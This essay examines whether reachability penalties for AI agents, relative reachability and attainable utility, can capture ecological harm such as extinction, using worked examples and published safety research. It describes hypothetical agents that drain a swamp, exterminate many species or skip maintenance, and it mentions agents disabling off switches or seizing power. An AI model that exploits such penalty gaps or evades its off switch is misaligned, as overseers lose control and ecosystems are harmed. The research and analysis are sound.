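# Can Penalties on Irreversible Change Stand In for Ecological Harm by AI Agents?

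## What are reachability penalties, and what kinds of ecological harm are at issue?

A reachability penalty reduces an artificial intelligence (AI) agent's reward when the agent makes states of the world harder or impossible to reach. AI safety researchers have worked on such penalties since the 2010s to make agents careful about damage that nobody thought to forbid. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder an agent has made it to reach other states. Much ecological harm seems well suited to this kind of penalty, since a lost species does not return and a swamp takes far longer to form than to drain. How well the penalty tracks ecological harm depends on what it counts and on the type of harm.

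### A plantation and the wetland beside it

An AI agent might control the water gates, pumps and fertiliser of an oil palm plantation in Southeast Asia, with the instruction to raise the yield. The plantation borders a peat swamp forest, which the instruction does not mention. Oil palm tolerates flooding poorly, and a long flood cuts the yield, according to the review *Impacts of and adaptation to climate change on the oil palm*. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the water level low, and canals that drain the plantation can also drain the swamp.

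The drop in water level can be large. *Temporal dynamics of soil microbial C and N cycles with GHG fluxes*, a field study of this kind of conversion, reports that groundwater in the swamp forest ranged from 11.1 cm below the peat surface to 8.5 cm above it. It fell to 104 cm below the surface once canals and drains were in place, and managers of the oil palm plantation kept it within about 50 cm of the surface. *How does nitrogen application impact soil respiration and CH4 emissions?* explains that drained peat sinks and gives off greenhouse gases, and that the sinking eventually brings flooding back. An agent that plans only a few harvests ahead would have no reason to avoid these long-term effects.

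This agent is hypothetical, and commercial farming has not gone nearly so far. Morrison (2026), in *The first job AI found on farm?*, reports that a group of large UK farms uses AI mainly to manage data, with little autonomous decision-making. Researchers have gone further in simulation. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) describes language-model agents that manage irrigation and fertiliser through a simulated growing season of 241 days. Its three main metrics are cumulative reward, maximum yield and total resource use, and neither yield nor resource use measures effects on land beyond the field.

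### The vocabulary of agents

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An agent is the system that chooses what to do. A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment; for the plantation, it might list the water level in each canal, the age of the palms and the nutrients in the soil. An action is something the agent can do in one step, such as opening a gate, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as high as possible. In the usual formulation, later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

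A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Draining the swamp is a side effect if the plantation could have raised its yield some other way.

By definition, a state includes only what is modelled. If the description covers only water levels inside the plantation, then no state includes the swamp's frogs and trees, and a penalty that compares states cannot reflect their loss.

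The obvious remedy for the plantation would be an explicit rule against draining the swamp, and such rules work when the designer knows which harm to forbid. *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025), for example, simulates species that prey on one another in a cycle. A learning system controls how one species moves and hunts, and its reward is normally the size of that species' population. The reward drops to −1 if the species dies out or its population falls below 0.05, a level at which extinction will probably follow. The system then has to avoid overhunting its prey, because if the prey died out, the whole community would collapse.

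But someone had to write that penalty for that species and set its threshold. Krakovna and colleagues object that listing disruptions, or defining them through features chosen in advance, takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex environments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for AI agents, likewise argues for a general heuristic against side effects, especially irreversible or hard-to-reverse ones. The problem is still relevant to newer systems, and *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models will accept a fuel cost to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions.

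No published experiment seems to have tested a reachability penalty in an ecological model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), which applies reinforcement learning to fisheries and ecological tipping points, is among the closest work. Krakovna and colleagues ran their experiments in gridworlds, toy environments made of a few squares, with vases, boxes and plates of sushi. We therefore have to reason from the penalty's definition to work out what it would do in a forest or a lake.

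### Intended and unintended damage

Krakovna and colleagues use two household examples to separate damage that a task requires from damage that it does not. In the first, an agent has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. The agent would by default break the vase, though it could go around it and arrive slightly later. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which it cannot do without breaking eggs. Both kinds of breakage are irreversible, but a good safeguard should prevent only the first.

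A flat prohibition fails this test. If the agent may never make its starting state unreachable, it may never break an egg, however much anyone wants the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, so that at each step the agent receives

r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task, d is the size of the agent's impact and β is a number that sets how heavily impact weighs against reward. Two design choices determine d. The baseline is the state with which the penalty compares the actual one, for instance the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure turns the difference between the two into a number, which in a reachability penalty reflects how much harder it has become to reach certain states. This is still the usual design: *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes side-effect methods as typically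 setting a baseline, often one of inaction, and penalising deviations from it.

In an invented example, β is 30, and breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as an impact of 0.2, penalized once. Each breakage then subtracts 6 points from the agent's score. If the agent loses 2 points for the extra time it takes to go around the vase, it goes around. If the omelette earns 50 points, the agent breaks the eggs and ends up with 44.

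A weakness of this formula is that it considers only the size of the reward and the size of the penalty, not what the designer intended. Suppose draining the swamp also counts as an impact of 0.2 and adds 50 points' worth of palm oil. The agent drains it and incurs the 6-point penalty, as it did for the eggs, even if a slightly less profitable way of raising the yield would have spared the swamp.

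A larger β would prevent this, but someone has to choose its value. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300. For each penalty in each gridworld, they kept the value that gave the best results on a performance function, a score hidden from the agent that expresses what the designer truly wants. A plantation has no such score unless someone has already decided what the swamp is worth, which is much of the work a general penalty was supposed to save.

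### Three kinds of ecological harm

Extinction has the most precise definition. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes a species as extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", according to the Northern Territory Government's *IUCN categories* page. A species that survives only in captivity, in cultivation or as a naturalised population well outside its past range counts as extinct in the wild. Breeders can in principle reverse extinction in the wild by returning captive animals to their old range, but nobody has yet restored a species after its last individual died.

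The closest attempt to bring back an extinct species involved the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat. The last one died in 2000, and in 2003 scientists used her preserved cells to produce a clone, which lived for a few minutes (Rutherford, 2025, *Dire wolves remain very extinct*). More recent claims rest on other methods. Nield (2026), in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*, reports an argument published in *Biology Letters* that some of these methods don't bring a species back, because a species is more than its DNA.

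Habitat loss is a looser term. UNEP's *habitat loss*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Environment Programme, gives two definitions. One is a decline in habitat quality that lowers a species' survival or breeding success. The other is a loss of suitable habitat so complete that the species no longer occurs in the area. The first is close to degradation, which IPBES's *habitat degradation*, from the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, defines as the processes that reduce habitat quality. To keep the two terms distinct, habitat loss here means that an area has stopped being suitable for a given species. The same change can affect species differently, so drainage that drives out a swamp fish may suit a grassland bird.

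People can often undo part of a habitat loss. *Benefits of tropical peatland rewetting for subsidence reduction and forest regrowth* (Hooijer, Vernimmen and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-and-a-half-year trial on 4,800 hectares of former acacia plantation on peat in Sumatra. Planters had drained and cleared the original forest in 2011 and 2012. From 2015, workers blocked the drainage canals with 257 dams of compacted peat. In the wettest part of the old plantation, the sinking of the peat surface slowed from 3.1 to 1.5 cm a year. By 2021, nine years after the clearing, 57 native tree species that no one had planted were growing there.

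These results are encouraging but have limits. The researchers had few measurements from before the dams, and they surveyed trees where conditions were best, within 150 metres of surviving forest. Acacia still made up the whole upper canopy, and the peat, which is 7 to 10 metres thick and took millennia to build up, was still sinking. The water came back within a few years and some of the trees within a decade, but the lost peat will not return on any human timescale.

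The recovery also needed excavators, a landowner willing to retire a plantation and, very probably, seed from the forest next door. These needs affect the penalty because Krakovna and colleagues define reachability by what the agent itself could bring about. An agent that can open and close gates but cannot build dams might be unable to restore the wet swamp, even though a restoration team could.

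Ecosystem collapse concerns a whole type of ecosystem. In its guidelines for the Red List of Ecosystems, IUCN (2024) treats an ecosystem type as collapsed when it is virtually certain that the type has lost its defining features everywhere it occurred and no longer sustains its characteristic native species. Draining one swamp among many would therefore be a local collapse at most. IUCN also stresses that collapse differs from extinction because a collapsed ecosystem turns into a different one instead of vanishing.

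The Aral Sea in Central Asia is the standard example of ecosystem collapse. Irrigation took so much water from its two rivers that the sea shrank and turned salty. Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*, date the collapse to between 1976 and 1989, when most of the sea's native life disappeared. The sea once held 20 species of fish and yielded a catch of 44,000 tonnes, but by the end of that period the commercial catch was zero. Saline lakes and desert plains have replaced it.

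A collapse of this kind may in theory be reversible, given a long time or the return of the missing species and functions, but IUCN finds that this rarely happens. Parts of the old system may no longer exist, such as the Aral salmon, which is apparently extinct. The original pressure may still be at work, the new system may resist change, and restoration may be impossible or too expensive. When recovery needs constant intervention, people seldom keep it up. Responsibility is also more widely spread than on a single plantation, since no one farm emptied the Aral Sea or could refill it.

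### What it means for the penalty to be a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in order to learn about or control another quantity. Ecologists use proxies constantly, and the Aral Sea shows how they choose between them. Keith and colleagues regard the sea's volume as a reasonable proxy for its condition, because volume affects salinity and salinity determines which animals survive. Surface area is easier to measure from satellites but less directly connected to the sea's condition. By their figures, the sea still had between 59% and 83% of its former surface when the ecosystem collapsed, so anyone watching only for the water to disappear would have noticed the collapse too late.

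A reachability penalty is a proxy in the same sense. It measures lost options, which are meant to stand in for harm. This proxy can fail in two ways.

One problem is that the penalty misses real harm. In *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the method, Krakovna (2018) accepts that people may care about some effects that do not reduce future options. If the plantation agent dries out the swamp for one season, thousands of young fish may die, and the population may recover within a few years. A penalty based only on whether a state can still be reached at all could be zero in this case.

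The opposite failure is to penalise something harmless or good. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible but welcome. When the relative reachability penalty used the starting state as its baseline, agents took the plate off the belt, although they gained no reward for doing so. A different baseline fixes this, but it is harder to exempt beneficial changes that the agent itself makes. In Sumatra, all the peat dams were still intact in 2023, six to eight years after they were built. If the plantation agent built dams like these and could not remove them, it could no longer return the swamp to its drained states, and a penalty that counts every lost state equally would count the restoration against it.

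Keith and colleagues faced a similar problem in deciding what a Red List of Ecosystems should measure. They chose not to use ecosystem services, the benefits people draw from nature, as a proxy for biodiversity. Services may remain stable while species disappear, because several species can do the same job, and some processes that improve services increase the risk to biodiversity.

Adjusting β fixes neither failure. Raising it makes the agent more cautious about every change d counts, including harmless ones, but adds no protection for anything d leaves out.

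## How is a loss of reachable states turned into a number?

The impact d in the formula r − β·d is a single number, but one action can make some states permanently unreachable and others only slower to reach. Krakovna and colleagues calculate d from how easily the agent could get from one particular state to another.

### Reachability and unreachability

Let x be the state the agent is in and y a state it might want to get to. The reachability of y from x is

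R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, E is the average over chance events, and max_π is the best result any policy can achieve. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state a hundred steps away has 0.37. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has 0.

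If γ is exactly 1, R is the undiscounted reachability of y. This is the agent's highest possible probability of ever reaching y, however long that takes. Suppose an agent has one chance to reseed a meadow, and reseeding works seven times out of ten. The undiscounted reachability of the restored meadow is then 0.7. If nothing in the environment is random, undiscounted reachability is always 0 or 1.

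The simplest penalty built on R is unreachability, which depends only on how hard it has become to get to the baseline state:

d = 1 − R(current; baseline)

The undiscounted version penalises only changes that the agent might be unable to undo, while the discounted version also penalises changes that take time to undo. Both give the maximum penalty of 1 to any change that the agent certainly cannot undo, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. If the baseline is the starting state, a plantation agent that fells one ancient tree incurs the full penalty, and draining the whole swamp afterwards adds nothing to it.

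Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to remove this ceiling effect. It takes every state into account, including the many that are neither the baseline nor the current state:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula compares how reachable s is now with how reachable it would have been from the baseline. It counts any drop in reachability, and the max sets any gain to zero. The penalty is the average of these values over all states. It lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the agent closes off more states.

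### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in Box, one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move, so without a penalty it takes the short route.

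Both routes make the starting state unreachable. After the longer route, the agent can push the box back from the right, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, which gives the agent no reason to take the longer one. Relative reachability differs between the routes because a box stuck in the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

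The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a basic method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state in a table. Each trained for 10,000 episodes, and the scores are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds. A score of 0 means the box ended up in the corner, and 1 means the agent took the safe route. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines: the starting state, the state had the agent never acted, and the state had it skipped only its last action. An agent with no penalty also scored 0. Relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline, as did attainable utility, a related measure that compares goals instead of states. In the Sushi and Vase gridworlds, however, the choice of baseline mattered a great deal.

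Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later found the same weakness in a slightly different method. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, they rewarded agents for keeping the starting state reachable, and these agents pushed the box into the corner too. The agents also failed in puzzles where the task was to collect coins from among several boxes. A coin disappears when the agent collects it, so collecting the first coin made the starting state unreachable. After that, the reward no longer discouraged irreversible changes, and the agents wedged all the boxes, two in one puzzle and three in the other. Most jobs on a real plantation also involve an irreversible step, so an all-or-nothing measure would probably fail there early on.

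### A forest and a beetle

An invented example with four states shows the arithmetic of relative reachability. A plot of land is either forest or cleared, and a beetle found only on that plot is either alive or extinct. The agent needs one step to clear the forest and one step to kill off the beetle. Regrowth takes fifty steps, during which the agent does nothing else. The beetle survives clearing, but its extinction is permanent. A full model would treat each stage of regrowth as a separate state, but the example omits those stages to keep the count at four.

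The baseline is the intact plot. With γ = 0.99, the reachabilities are:

| State to be reached | From the intact plot | After clearing | After killing the beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, beetle alive | 1 | 0.605 | 0 |
| Cleared, beetle alive | 0.990 | 1 | 0 |
| Forest, beetle extinct | 0.990 | 0.599 | 1 |
| Cleared, beetle extinct | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Clearing lowers the reachability of the intact plot from 1 to 0.99^50, or 0.605, a drop of 0.395. It also lowers the reachability of a forest without the beetle by 0.391, because the agent would now need fifty-one steps to reach it instead of one. Both cleared states have become easier to reach, so they count as zero. The penalty is (0.395 + 0 + 0.391 + 0) / 4, or about 0.197.

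Killing the beetle makes both states with a living beetle permanently unreachable. The penalty is (1 + 0.990 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.498.

Without discounting, clearing has a penalty of 0, because the agent can still eventually reach all four states. Killing the beetle has a penalty of 0.5, because it makes two of the four states unreachable.

In the discounted version, the penalty for the beetle species' extinction is about two and a half times the penalty for clearing the forest. This ratio follows from the regrowth time and the discount factor, not from a judgment about how much the species and the forest are worth. If the forest regrew more slowly, the two penalties would be closer.

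The amount an action adds to the penalty also depends on the order of events. If the agent clears the plot after killing the beetle, the discounted penalty measured against the intact plot rises from 0.498 to 0.594. This increase of 0.096 is about half of what clearing adds while the beetle is alive, because one of the two forest states is already unreachable. Unreachability would stay at 1 throughout.

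### From states to goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility, which asks how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, it is

d = (1/|G|) · Σ_g |V_g(baseline) − V_g(current)|

G is a set of goals, each with its own reward function, and |G| is the number of goals. V_g(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal g starting from state s.

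Three goals are enough for the plot. The first gives a point for every step on which the forest stands, the second for every step on which the beetle is alive, and the third for every step on which the land is open. With γ = 0.99, a point on every step forever adds up to 100. Clearing lowers the attainable total for the forest goal from 100 to 60.5 and leaves the beetle goal at 100. If the agent can keep cleared land open, the total for the open-land goal rises from 99 to 100. The penalty is the average absolute change, which is 13.5. Killing the beetle lowers the total for the beetle goal from 100 to 0 and changes nothing else, so its penalty is 33.3.

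The one-point gain for open land adds to the penalty because the formula uses absolute differences. Turner and colleagues chose these for safety, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But absolute differences also penalize improvements, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can get in the way of desirable change. For example, an agent that replanted the cleared plot would incur a penalty.

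The result also depends on which goals are in G. Without the beetle goal, killing the beetle would incur no penalty. Turner and colleagues used reward functions that gave every state a random value, which avoided choosing goals by hand. They used 30 by default, but five were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworld. In the plot example, the most valuable of the four states for a random goal includes a living beetle about half the time. The chance that five random goals all assign their highest value to states without one is therefore only about 1 in 32, which may explain why so few can be enough.

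Relative reachability and attainable utility are two cases of a more general formula, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current))

The index x runs over whatever the designer treats as a source of value, V_x is how much of that value a state offers, w_x is a weight, and f turns each difference into a contribution to the penalty. For relative reachability, x runs over states, V_x is the reachability of state x, every weight is 1/|S|, and f counts only decreases. For attainable utility, x runs over goals, every weight is 1/|G|, and f is the absolute value. A designer could also let x run over ecological variables, such as population size.

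### Equal weights

Equal weights avoid the need to decide which states matter, but they can give very different losses the same penalty. Suppose the plot also contains a boulder that the agent can split. There are now eight states, and splitting the boulder makes the four with a whole boulder unreachable. The undiscounted penalty is 0.5, the same as for exterminating the beetle.

Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight and learning the weights from human feedback. In the plot, heavier weights on the states with a living beetle would make the penalty for extinction larger than the penalty for splitting a boulder.

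*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong without such judgements. An AI system runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty gives it a reason to choose the reaction that produces the least waste, even if most of that waste is toxic and another reaction would release a larger amount of harmless gas. Adjusting β does not help either. The value-difference formula could include a better judgement, but Lindner and colleagues regard how to specify the values as an unsolved problem.

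Reachability also omits everything about returning to a state except the time it takes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would bring a large negative reward. A restoration that would bankrupt the plantation therefore counts the same as a free one that takes equally long.

### What the calculation requires

To compute relative reachability exactly, the agent needs the reachability of every state from every other state. Four states give 16 pairs, counting each state with itself. A map of 100 patches, each either forest or cleared, has 2^100 states (about 10^30) and so about 10^60 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

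The experiments also relied on a perfect model of the environment to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent estimated reachability from its own experience. It first assumed that no state could be reached from any other, then revised this whenever it found a route.

Under that starting assumption, an agent that had never watched a cleared forest plot for fifty steps would treat regrowth as impossible, and the penalty for clearing would be 0.498, the same as for extinction. In a gridworld, the agent can break things thousands of times until its estimates are right, but for a real forest it would have to learn in a simulation, and the penalty would be only as accurate as the simulated ecology.

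Approximate measures of lost reachability exist, but they are less reliable than exact ones. The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues rewards an agent for remaining able to reach randomly chosen goal states. With a baseline and no chance events, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The exact version wedged no boxes in the two-box coin puzzle but ran out of memory on the three-box one. A neural network estimating the same quantity could run on both, but agents using it still caused 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three, compared with 2 and 3 for agents without any such reward.

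Attainable utility has scaled to larger environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress its view of the grid into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. In the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the penalised agent did 61% less damage to bystander cells than an ordinary agent and earned slightly more reward. In another task, the penalty cut the damage by only a quarter.

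This is a large gain in scale, but nobody chose what the single number represents. A network that compresses a whole landscape this way would probably keep the features that vary most across the view, which are unlikely to include a rare beetle.

### Learning irreversibility from experience

Another approach is to learn which changes are irreversible without comparing states in pairs or simulating an alternative history. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to give each state a score that tends to rise as time passes. Reversible movements leave the score roughly level, because they happen in both directions, while irreversible changes raise it. The penalty is the size of any rise. In a small world full of vases, the score rose by about the same amount each time an agent broke one, so it effectively counted broken vases.

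The network needed data from an agent acting at random. Rahaman and colleagues note that recordings of a skilled pottery restorer could teach it that broken vases turn into whole ones. A random agent avoids this problem but may never visit much of a complex environment. When the researchers added a clock to the state, the score also came to track it. The age of the palms on a plantation is a clock of this kind, since it rises steadily whatever the agent does.

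*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) directly estimates whether an agent can get back to a state it has left. It records how often the agent returns within K steps and penalises actions that it rarely comes back from. In a gridworld beside a cliff, this penalty on its own slightly increased falls, from 2.21 per episode with ordinary Q-learning to 2.38. A rollback rule that cancelled a bad move and put the agent back where it had been reduced falls to 0.004 per episode, but no one can undo an extinction this way.

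The estimate would also be misleading for the forest plot. The best K in the cliff world was 2, and with any K below 50, clearing the forest would look as permanent as killing the beetle. Even a longer window would record only whether the agent actually returned to the earlier state, so an agent with no reason to let the forest regrow would never learn that regrowth was possible.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) provides a stricter test, mostly with simulated robots. The software saves a simulation's exact state, searches for a way back to the starting conditions, and labels the state irrecoverable if the search fails. They argue that methods that infer reversibility from the direction of time can miss irrecoverable states. An object that has fallen out of reach lies still, so successive moments look the same forwards and backwards, just as they do for an object resting safely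 on a table.

An estimator trained on the simulator's labels did much better. In all but the easiest setting, it predicted when a cube would slide off a table with a score of 0.976 to 0.996, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But predicting the fall did not always prevent it. In the hardest setting, the cube was lost in 95% of runs with or without a safety override, because the robot arm could not get in front of it.

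These recent estimators measure the chance of returning to an earlier state, so a penalty built on them would have the same flaw that unreachability had in Box. It could not distinguish one permanent loss from a hundred. The estimators also depend on the setting they were trained in. Shaik and Venkataraman found that detectors working from camera images did not transfer between families of tasks whose failures look different. The labels for these detectors can come only from a simulator, because no one can save a real environment, test whether it recovers, and then restore it.

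## Do these penalties register the extinction of a species?

A reachability penalty should handle extinction better than the other two kinds of ecological harm. As with the beetle, once the species is extinct, every state in which it is alive has a reachability of zero from then on, whatever the discount factor.

How early the penalty responds depends on what the model records about the species. If the model records a frog species only as alive or extinct, the agent can cut its numbers from 10,000 to a dozen without incurring any penalty. A model that tracks numbers and includes chance can respond earlier. Suppose a dozen frogs have at best a 40% chance of recovering. The reachability of a healthy frog population then falls from 1 to 0.4 while some frogs are still alive. But someone has to estimate that 40% chance, as well as how the risk rises as habitat shrinks and how long a doomed species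 can linger, a delay that ecologists call extinction debt.

### The cost of each further extinction

The penalty also has to add up several extinctions sensibly. An imaginary island with n species, each either alive or extinct, shows how it does so. The agent can exterminate any living species, and extinction is permanent. The agent can reach all 2^n possible states from the intact island.

After one extinction, the agent can reach only the states in which that species is extinct, which are half of all states. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is then the share of states lost, so the first extinction adds 0.5. The second halves the number of reachable states again and adds 0.25. In general, the k-th extinction adds 2^(−k), and the total penalty after k extinctions is 1 − 2^(−k).

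| Extinctions so far | Cost of the latest one | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.99902 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10^(−31) | almost exactly 1 |

These figures don't depend on which species die or on whether the island has a hundred species or a million. Krakovna and colleagues work through the smallest case in an appendix, where breaking one of two vases incurs a penalty of 1/2. So relative reachability only partly removes the ceiling effect of unreachability. On the island, the penalty for a hundred extinctions is larger than the penalty for one, but less than twice as large.

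This could lead an agent to prefer the larger harm. Suppose β is 30, each extermination adds 1 point of yield, and the agent is penalized for each extinction once, when it happens. Exterminating one species adds 1 point and incurs a penalty of 15, so the agent leaves it alone. Exterminating a hundred species adds 100 points and incurs a penalty of just under 30, for a net gain of about 70. A larger β raises the number of extinctions needed for a net gain, but the total penalty can never exceed β.

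Discounting makes the problem worse because it shrinks the penalty for the first extinction as the number of species grows. If each extermination takes one step and γ is 0.99, the penalty on an island with n species is 0.5 × 0.995^(n−1). That is about 0.30 for 100 species and 0.003 for 1,000. In the average state, half of the species are extinct. On a species-rich island such states are hundreds of steps away, so discounting gives them little weight even before the agent has done anything.

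### What weights can repair

The weights on states that Krakovna and colleagues suggest could in principle correct this, but an obvious choice, weighting each state by the number of species alive in it, barely changes the penalty. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the penalty for k extinctions among n species is 1 − (1 − k/n) × 2^(−k). On an island with 100 species, the penalty is 0.505 for the first extinction and 0.999 for the first ten together.

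Only one set of weights gives every extinction the same penalty. It assigns 1/n to each state in which a single species is alive and all the others are extinct, and zero to every other state, including the intact island. Each extinction makes exactly one of the weighted states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/n. Nobody who was asked to rate islands would come up with these weights. People giving feedback would presumably rate the intact island highest. But the first extinction makes the intact island unreachable, whichever species is lost, so a heavy weight on that state adds a large penalty for the first extinction and none for later ones.

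A designer could also vary the weights on the single-species states, for example by using 0.2 for a rare bird and 0.001 for a common moss. Each species lost then adds a fixed amount to the penalty. This solves the counting problem, but the designer makes all the ecological judgements when choosing the weights, and the reachability calculation adds only that the loss is permanent. The designer could get the same result by applying the value-difference formula to species instead of states.

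The weights cannot express some ecological judgements. If three insect species pollinate the same tree, losing the last of them matters more than losing the first. The penalty for losing a species equals the total weight of the states in which it is alive and every species already lost is extinct. Each extinction shrinks that set of states, so as long as no weight is negative, earlier extinctions never raise the penalty for losing another species. The penalty would reflect the importance of the last pollinator only if the model also predicted that the tree would die out without it.

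### Rats and a native bird

The same calculation applies to species that people want to be rid of. Rats that arrive on an island by ship can wipe out birds that evolved without such predators, so conservationists try to eradicate the rats. A model with one native bird species and one rat population has four states. Exterminating the birds or eradicating the rats makes two of those states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 in either case.

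The penalty can even be lower if the agent lets the bird die. Suppose the rats will eat the last of the birds unless the agent intervenes, and the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent never acted, which is that the rats live and the bird goes extinct. An agent that eradicates the rats in time can no longer reach the state with rats and no bird. That is one state in four, so the agent incurs a penalty of 0.25. Saving the bird doesn't reduce this penalty, because the formula sets gains to zero. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues' appendix includes the same calculation for two vases, where the penalty is 1/4 for a state with only one vase broken when the baseline has only the other broken.

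A wider model can break this symmetry in the right direction. Rats live all over the world, so an agent that could ship some back to the island has not lost any state for good, whereas a bird found only on that island would be gone everywhere if it died out there. But the penalty then depends on whether the agent could reintroduce the rats, which nobody wants it to do. If harbour controls stop the agent from importing rats, the full penalty for eradicating them returns. The symmetry also remains for a parasite or disease that people want to eliminate everywhere.

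Weights can also resolve this if someone gives the rats a weight of zero. Every rat species is native somewhere, so the weight would have to depend on place as well as species.

### Whose options count

A state is reachable only if the agent itself can bring it about. If a plantation agent's only pump breaks and the agent cannot repair it, every state with a working pump becomes unreachable. In a model that includes the pump and a bird, the penalty for losing either one is 0.5, although any mechanic could replace the pump.

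In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) deliberately used a penalty on lost options to protect equipment. In his toy world, an agent makes petrol cars and will later be told to switch to electric ones. The machinery for electric cars breaks beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stops to maintain it at step 3. Holtman had designed the agent to ignore future changes in its instructions, so it skipped the maintenance. Once he added a large penalty for losing the ability to make electric cars, it did the maintenance. He notes that his aim was to keep the agent's own sensors and machinery flexible, not necessarily to protect its wider environment.

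In July 2020, Holtman discussed the limits of such penalties with Victoria Krakovna and Alex Turner, lead author on *Conservative Agency*, in the comments on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). The discussion began when another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, remarked that a pedestrian's death is bad, while a pigeon's flying off the road is fine, and concluded that a penalty needs more "semantic structure", meaning explicit information about what things are and why they matter. Krakovna disagreed about this example, arguing that a count of lost options already separates the two cases because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than startling the pigeon.

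Holtman answered with a harder case, in which a mobile agent has to drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have particular judgments about how these lives compare, and he doubted that tuning the constants in a count of lost options could reproduce those judgments.

Turner replied that he mainly wanted impact penalties to stop very capable agents from seizing power, which he thought would not require semantic structure. For ordinary side effects, he expected to need semantic structure when the harm depends on human values, as with pigeons and cats, or when it is too far from the agent to count as a lost option for the agent. His example of the second case was vases breaking on the other side of the planet, which would never affect the agent's attainable values.

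Krakovna accepted that penalties would probably need some semantic structure, but she wanted as little as possible. She thought agents might learn it without direct human input, such as by observing how people have arranged the world. What they learned could then be used to weight states in the penalty, such as those in which pigeons or cats are alive. Holtman answered that even a learned measure needs some human signal to define what counts as bad. An owner who presses a "do not like" button sends only one bit, but decides to press it based on everything they know about what matters.

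The island example supports Holtman's doubts. Losing a bird species closes off as many options as losing a population of rats, so no value of β will distinguish the two losses. Learned weights might, but it is unclear whether an agent could learn them by observation. If ships brought rats to an island long ago, the agent could conclude that people wanted rats there. It would also learn little about the value of a rare beetle that few people have noticed, because the beetle has hardly influenced how people arranged their surroundings.

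Whether Turner's point about distance holds depends on the measure. Exact relative reachability does register a remote extinction, provided the state description includes the species. If fertiliser from the plantation wipes out a snail species far downstream, every state in which that species survives becomes unreachable, even if the agent never goes near the river. But the exact measure is impractical outside toy environments, and a small sample of goals or states based on the agent's surroundings would probably leave the snail out.

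The size of the penalty also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the agent on an island with 100 species can exterminate only one of them, a bird. From the intact island it can reach two of the 2^100 states, and exterminating the bird makes one of those two unreachable. The penalty is then 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^(−31), which is practically zero. The same extinction carried a penalty of 0.5 when the agent could exterminate any species. A designer can restore the penalty to 0.5 by averaging only over the states that the agent can reach.

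### Frozen cells and edited wolves

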